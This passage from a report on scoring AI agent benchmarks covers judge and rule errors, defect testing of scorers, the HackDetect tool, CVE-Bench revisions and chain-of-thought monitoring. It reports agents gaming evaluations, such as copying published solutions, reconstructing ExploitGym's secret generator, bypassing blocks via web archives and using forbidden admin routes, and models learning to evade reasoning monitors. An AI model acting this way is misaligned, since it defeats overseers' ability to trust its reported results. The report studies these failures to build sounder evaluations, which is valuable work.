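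Scale AI's judge scored three identical copies of one result 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the programmatic check gave all three the same score. The checks also agreed with the judge on 99.5 percent of the items the judge passed. That figure leaves out the items the judge failed, so it can't show whether the checks corrected any of the judge's false fails.

Rules err in the opposite direction and reject good work that looks unusual. Shi and colleagues describe a task in OSWorld 2.0 that has dozens of steps but is graded by a single comparison against a reference file. A leading model scored 0 on it and two weaker models scored 1. Rules also miss whatever they don't cover, such as the express-delivery plan in the shop. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the parts of the environment that should have stayed the same as well as those that should have changed. However, the evaluator then has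 to list every legitimate side effect, and each omission creates false fails.

### Testing the scorer on broken work

Evaluators usually test a new check by giving it a correct result. Scale AI used coding models to write 603 checks, and all of them gave the reference answers a full score. The company then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 checks failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it a perfect score. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with many minor items, so the total fell by only 0.4 to 10.7 percent.

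Full scores on reference answers don't show that a check can reject wrong ones, since a check that passes everything would give the same scores. Correct results test only a scorer's sensitivity, so testing its specificity requires broken results. The easiest broken result to produce is an empty one, which would have exposed the faults in WebArena and in the airline tasks of τ-bench.

Scale AI addresses diluted errors with a hard gate, which fails the whole document if a headline number is wrong. But if the gate itself is wrong, a good document gets no credit, as in the OSWorld 2.0 task. Gates therefore suit the few facts that would make the work useless if wrong. Testing with defects also covers only the defects that someone thought of, and human-written checks might have done better than these.

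Judges need the same tests. One of Scale AI's judges gave a perfect reference memo a score of only 0.5. The company traced the low score to software that extracted the memo's text and tables but dropped its charts. The judge had also given credit for chart items that it wrote it could not verify. When a vision model processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98. A "cannot verify" label that sends the item to a person would mean the judge doesn't have to guess.

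### Evidence the agent did not write

An agent's account of its own work can cause false passes, which evaluators can address by showing the judge what happened in the environment. Deleting the agent's reasoning from the judge's input is a cruder fix. It also removes the explanations of what the clicks did, and *Gaming the Judge* found that judges then reject more real successes. Evaluators can replace the lost information by recording the label of each button the agent pressed and reloading the relevant page after the run. This takes engineering for every environment, and evaluators often can't do it on a live website they don't control.

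A judge can also have to cite its evidence. Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a tool that looks for undeserved scores after a run has finished. Its judge examines one suspicious event at a time and can read the stored files but cannot run anything. To call a score misleading, it has to establish three links:

1. The benchmark exposed a shortcut.
2. The agent used it.
3. The scorer gave credit for the result.

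Each link must cite a specific event, file or score record. A program rejects citations to records that don't exist, but it cannot check whether the judge interpreted a real one correctly. An agent that opened a forbidden file but didn't use it keeps its pass, because the second link is missing. The second link isn't required when the scorer rewards an empty or invalid submission.

On 53 science runs that people had labelled, HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a published solution and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones. Its precision was high, at 94 percent, mainly because most of the labelled runs were copies. Its false alarm rate was 17 percent, and with only 12 honest runs it could be as high as 44 percent. Yet HackDetect flagged nothing in 820 runs from five other sets of tasks, so its false alarm rate there was below about 0.4 percent. Error rates measured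 on one benchmark may be very different on another.

### Two judges and a person

Adding a second judge from another developer reduces errors specific to one model, but it helps less when both judges make the same mistakes. ExploitGym used two such judges for most of its models and sent their disagreements to people.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 runs succeeded. A judge that passes 95 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures reports a success rate of 18.5 percent. With a second judge that has the same error rates, people can review the runs on which the two disagree. If the judges' errors are independent, both wrongly pass only nine failures, and they disagree on about 170 runs. Once people settle those correctly, the score is 10.9 percent, close to the true 10. If the judges share half their mistakes, people review only 95 runs, but 45 failures pass and the score is about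 14 percent.

High agreement between judges can mean that both are accurate or that both make the same errors. Choosing models from different developers probably reduces the shared errors, but the models may have learned from similar text. People should also read a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree. This work is on top of running the second judge and doing the 95 to 170 readings.

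### Tasks that can be solved, and credit for saying otherwise

Infeasible tasks push scores down and give agents a reason to cheat. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver, a program that completes each task to prove that it is possible. The evaluator should rerun it before each evaluation, because tasks can break later, as OSWorld's did. They also advise freezing the environment at release instead of relying on live websites.

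Writing a solver for a hard task can take a lot of work. On ExploitGym, an expert might need many hours to write one attack. Keeping only tasks that someone has already solved would make the benchmark easier and could exclude tasks that test the abilities evaluators most want to detect. Failing to find a solution also doesn't prove that a task is infeasible.

For these doubtful tasks, an evaluator can give credit for a correct report that the task can't be done. Suppose an agent thinks a task is 90 percent likely to be infeasible, and a faked success has a 20 percent chance of passing. If an honest report earns nothing, faking has the higher expected score. If a correct report earns full credit, reporting has an expected score of 90 percent, compared with 20 percent for faking. Whether such credit would have stopped OpenAI's agents in July is untested, and even an agent less inclined to cheat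 would need to recognise that its task is infeasible.

An agent that reports a task as infeasible must give a reason that someone can check, or it can earn credit by doing nothing, as on τ-bench's airline tasks. Evaluators should also score feasible and infeasible tasks separately, or an agent that calls every task infeasible will gain from each one that is. When a task is infeasible because of an accidental defect, a person has to investigate the report and, if it is right, remove the task for all agents. Credit for these reports may also tempt agents to give up early on tasks that are merely hard.

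### CVE-Bench before and after

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. Its builders used the checklist to revise it, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes the two main changes.

| Goal of the attack | Before | After | Tasks affected | Fall in agents' success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the application contact a forbidden server | Any contact with the server counted | Only contact from the application counts | 3 | up to 10 points |
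| Extract data by measuring the database's delays | A delay command in the log counted, even if it never ran | The agent must retrieve specified data | 9 | up to 32.5 points |

The builders found the first fault because an agent built on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been too hard for it. They read its runs and saw that it had contacted the server directly. Both faults were in programmatic checks, and the builders fixed them without adding a judge. The falls are the largest among the agents tested, so typical falls may be smaller.

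Version 2.0 also changed an application that had several weaknesses, each the subject of its own task. The builders closed some routes in each task so that agents could not solve all the tasks at once. This removes the need for a verdict on the agent's method, which ExploitGym relies on and which can be wrong. It is practical for known weaknesses but not for those that an agent might discover during the run. The builders also replaced the benchmark's fixed secrets with ones generated when it starts, in case models had memorised the old ones. In the July incident, however, agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its secrets, so random generation helps only if the agent can't reconstruct the generator's starting value.

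A fault in the grading software can also lower scores. Penetrify, a company that tested an agent on CVE-Bench, reports in an undated post that the grader crashed on several tasks and that the benchmark recorded each crash as a failed attack. The company benefits from a higher score and doesn't say how many results this affected. Still, evaluators can easily avoid the problem by recording a crash as "not graded" and running the grader again.

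### Five kinds of exposure

Shao and colleagues use the term protocol validity for the requirement that an agent need the intended ability to get the score. The protocol includes the scoring rule and everything the agent can see, change and learn from. They ran HackDetect on 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and sorted what it found into five kinds of exposure. Where they had a comparison score without the shortcut, they subtracted it from the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

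| What the benchmark exposed | Example | Extra score | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source of answers | Agents found the papers behind science questions | 0.447 | Remove clues to the source |
| Hidden files or state | Tests within the agent's reach | not measured | Store them separately |
| How the tasks are generated | The order of the variables revealed the answer | 0.621 | Vary or hide the generator's settings |
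| Feedback during the run | Repeated scores revealed the target | 0.835 | Limit the feedback |
| The scoring software | An empty submission received full credit | 1.00 | Validate submissions and attack the scorer in tests |

The gaps come from selected cases, so they show how bad a fault can be, not how common it is. The 0.447 gap is between science runs that closely matched the source paper and runs that did not, and other differences between the runs may explain some of it. HackDetect reported undeserved credit in 67 percent of the passing runs on Frontier Science, the set of science questions, but in none of the runs in five other sets. Searching for a paper is ordinary research and may not break any rule, but a benchmark of independent reasoning can't give credit for it.

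Isolation often makes a benchmark less realistic. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, where many projects keep their code, after agents looked there for the original fixes. The block worked for the SWE-bench family, but the benchmark software needed GitHub to install components, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code. Agents then searched web archives and software registries. The company could not block all access because some tasks need the web. One agent found a solution to a similar subproblem, which a good engineer would also do.

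According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolation. Evaluators of web agents can't adopt this approach directly, but they can use recorded or self-hosted copies of websites, which will gradually diverge from the real ones.

### Keeping the final judge out of tuning

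Developers need feedback to improve an agent, so it makes sense to use one judge for feedback and another for the published score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the training judge's score kept rising while judges not used in training detected the decline. The second judge helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's and developers rarely see its verdicts, because each time they use its score to choose a version of the agent, they are tuning the agent to that judge.

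Limiting attempts also reduces false passes. In the earlier example of an impossible task, cutting the attempts from 20 to 3 lowers the chance of one from 64 to 14 percent. But a limit hides an agent's real ability to improve by retrying. A benchmark can instead let the agent retry against a practice judge and send only its last submission to the final judge. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the false pass rate on that task stays at 5 percent, the rate for a single attempt, however often the agent retries.

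The evidence for replacing judges regularly is less direct. A developer who has tuned several generations of an agent against one judge may have unintentionally learned what it rewards, and a new judge would not reward all the same things. Shao and colleagues recommend auditing again whenever the tasks, agents or scorers change, because a stronger agent can find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. Scores from different years stop being comparable when the judge changes, but evaluators can keep old runs and have both judges grade them to measure how much of a change in scores comes from the judge.

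### Should graders see the reasoning?

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning may detect cheating that isn't clear from its actions. But if the judge's verdict becomes a training reward, the agent can learn to write reasoning that gets a favorable verdict. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines cover training, not deployment.

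One training practice separates graders, which affect the reward and read only the work, from monitors, which can read the reasoning because they don't affect the reward. An evaluator can do the same by giving the reasoning to a cheating detector but not to the judge of success. If the developer then trains on the filtered score, the detector becomes a grader because it now affects the reward.

A developer can break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how some graders saw the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which gave evidence that this exposure had not made the models harder to monitor.

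Withholding the reasoning removes only one of the pressures on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Better base models can also do more without written reasoning. Measures of this control and of what models can do without written reasoning are imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would work. Still, OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable, so evaluators who rely on the reasoning to catch cheating should expect that evidence to weaken.

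### Publishing the scoring rule or keeping it secret

The July agents had read the ExploitGym paper and spent days on a judge that OpenAI had not switched on. This looks like a reason to keep a judge's method secret, because an agent that knows the method can prepare its files to suit it, and a company can tune its agent to produce what the judge tends to pass.

But secrecy would not have stopped the agents from guessing, and their belief that the judge was strict delayed the easiest cheat. Publication also has large benefits, since Zhu and colleagues could find the faults in ten benchmarks because the code was open. They recommend releasing both the data and the scoring software, with measures against contamination. Hidden rules can cause correct work to fail. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that many tests required details missing from the task description.

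Adams and colleagues argue that telling agents not to copy existing solutions made it fair to penalise those that still did. Without that instruction, an agent that looked up a fix could have been doing what a normal user would want.

The best compromise is probably to publish what counts as success and which methods are forbidden, and to keep the details of the checking private, including the held-out tests, the seed used to generate secrets, the judge's exact prompt and which runs people will read. Cryptographers similarly publish their methods while keeping their keys secret. Independent auditors would need access to the private part, or nobody outside the company could discover that the judge was wrong. The private part also becomes less useful as developers submit repeatedly and learn from their scores, which is another reason to replace it over time.

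### What to report

Most of these choices reduce errors without removing them, so readers need to know how large the remaining errors are. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, 80 percent did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design, and none met every reporting item. A useful report would contain:

- the judge's false pass and false fail rates for each agent, with the number of labelled runs behind them
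- the raw score and, where those rates are reliable enough, the corrected score with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the rates
- the score with the method verdict on and off
- the number of tasks without a known solution, and the number of runs that crashed or went ungraded
- what the agent could see and what the evaluator withheld, which Shao and colleagues also ask for

Measuring a judge's error rates for each agent takes many labelled runs. Showing that its false pass rate is below 5 percent takes about 60 failed runs, all judged correctly. For ten agents, that is 600 labelled failures, in addition to any labelled successes. A small benchmark may have to publish rates pooled over all agents and warn that close rankings are unreliable. Publishing two scores also lets a company advertise the better one, so the benchmark should choose its main result before the runs begin.

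### One task, scored again

Suppose the shop benchmark asks an agent to change an order's address to 14 Mill Lane and tell the customer when the parcel will arrive. The instructions say to use the customer's own account. An agent attempts the task ten times. The original scorer, a single judge that reads the final message, passes nine of the runs.

| What happened | Runs | Original judge | New result |
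|---|---|---|---|
| Address saved and correct date given | 4 | pass | pass |
| "Save changes" never pressed | 2 | pass | fail |
| Address saved, express plan also bought | 1 | pass | fail |
| Address saved, wrong date given | 1 | pass | fail |
| Address saved through the administrator's panel | 1 | pass | depends on the method verdict |
| Agent reported that the order had already shipped | 1 | fail | rerun |

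The evaluator rescores the runs in six steps:

1. **Test the scorer.** A script completes the task on a fresh copy of the shop, which proves that the task is feasible. The evaluator then tries four defective results: an unchanged order, a wrong house number, an extra purchase and a message with the wrong date. The database check misses the purchase because it reads only the address. The evaluator extends it to the whole database and makes it accept "Ln" for "Lane".
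2. **Apply the fixed rule.** The check fails the two unsaved runs and the one with the express plan. One of the four good runs stored "14 Mill Ln", and it now passes.
3. **Investigate the report of an impossible task.** A person reads the shop's log and finds that this copy had been running for a week and had shipped the order automatically. The agent was right, so the evaluator records a correct report, resets the shop and runs the task again. This time the agent completes it.
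4. **Judge the message.** Seven runs remain. Two judges from different developers receive the request, the order page as it stood after the run and the agent's message, without its reasoning. They pass six and disagree about the one with the wrong date. A person compares the date with the order page and fails the run.
5. **Check the method.** The shop's log, which the agent cannot change, identifies the run that used the administrator's panel. The agent completed the task in six runs, five of them by the permitted route. For future runs, the evaluator logs the administrator out, so no one will need this verdict again.
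6. **Report the result.** The benchmark had already chosen the stricter count as its main result, so the score is 5 out of 10, with 6 out of 10 beside it. The original score was 9 out of 10.

To correct this score for the judges' remaining errors, the evaluator would estimate their error rates from labelled runs across the whole benchmark, because one disputed message is not enough. Chance affects this score more than the judges' errors do. With 5 successes in ten runs, the 95 percent interval is about 19 to 81 percent, so this task alone could not distinguish the agent from one that succeeded seven times.
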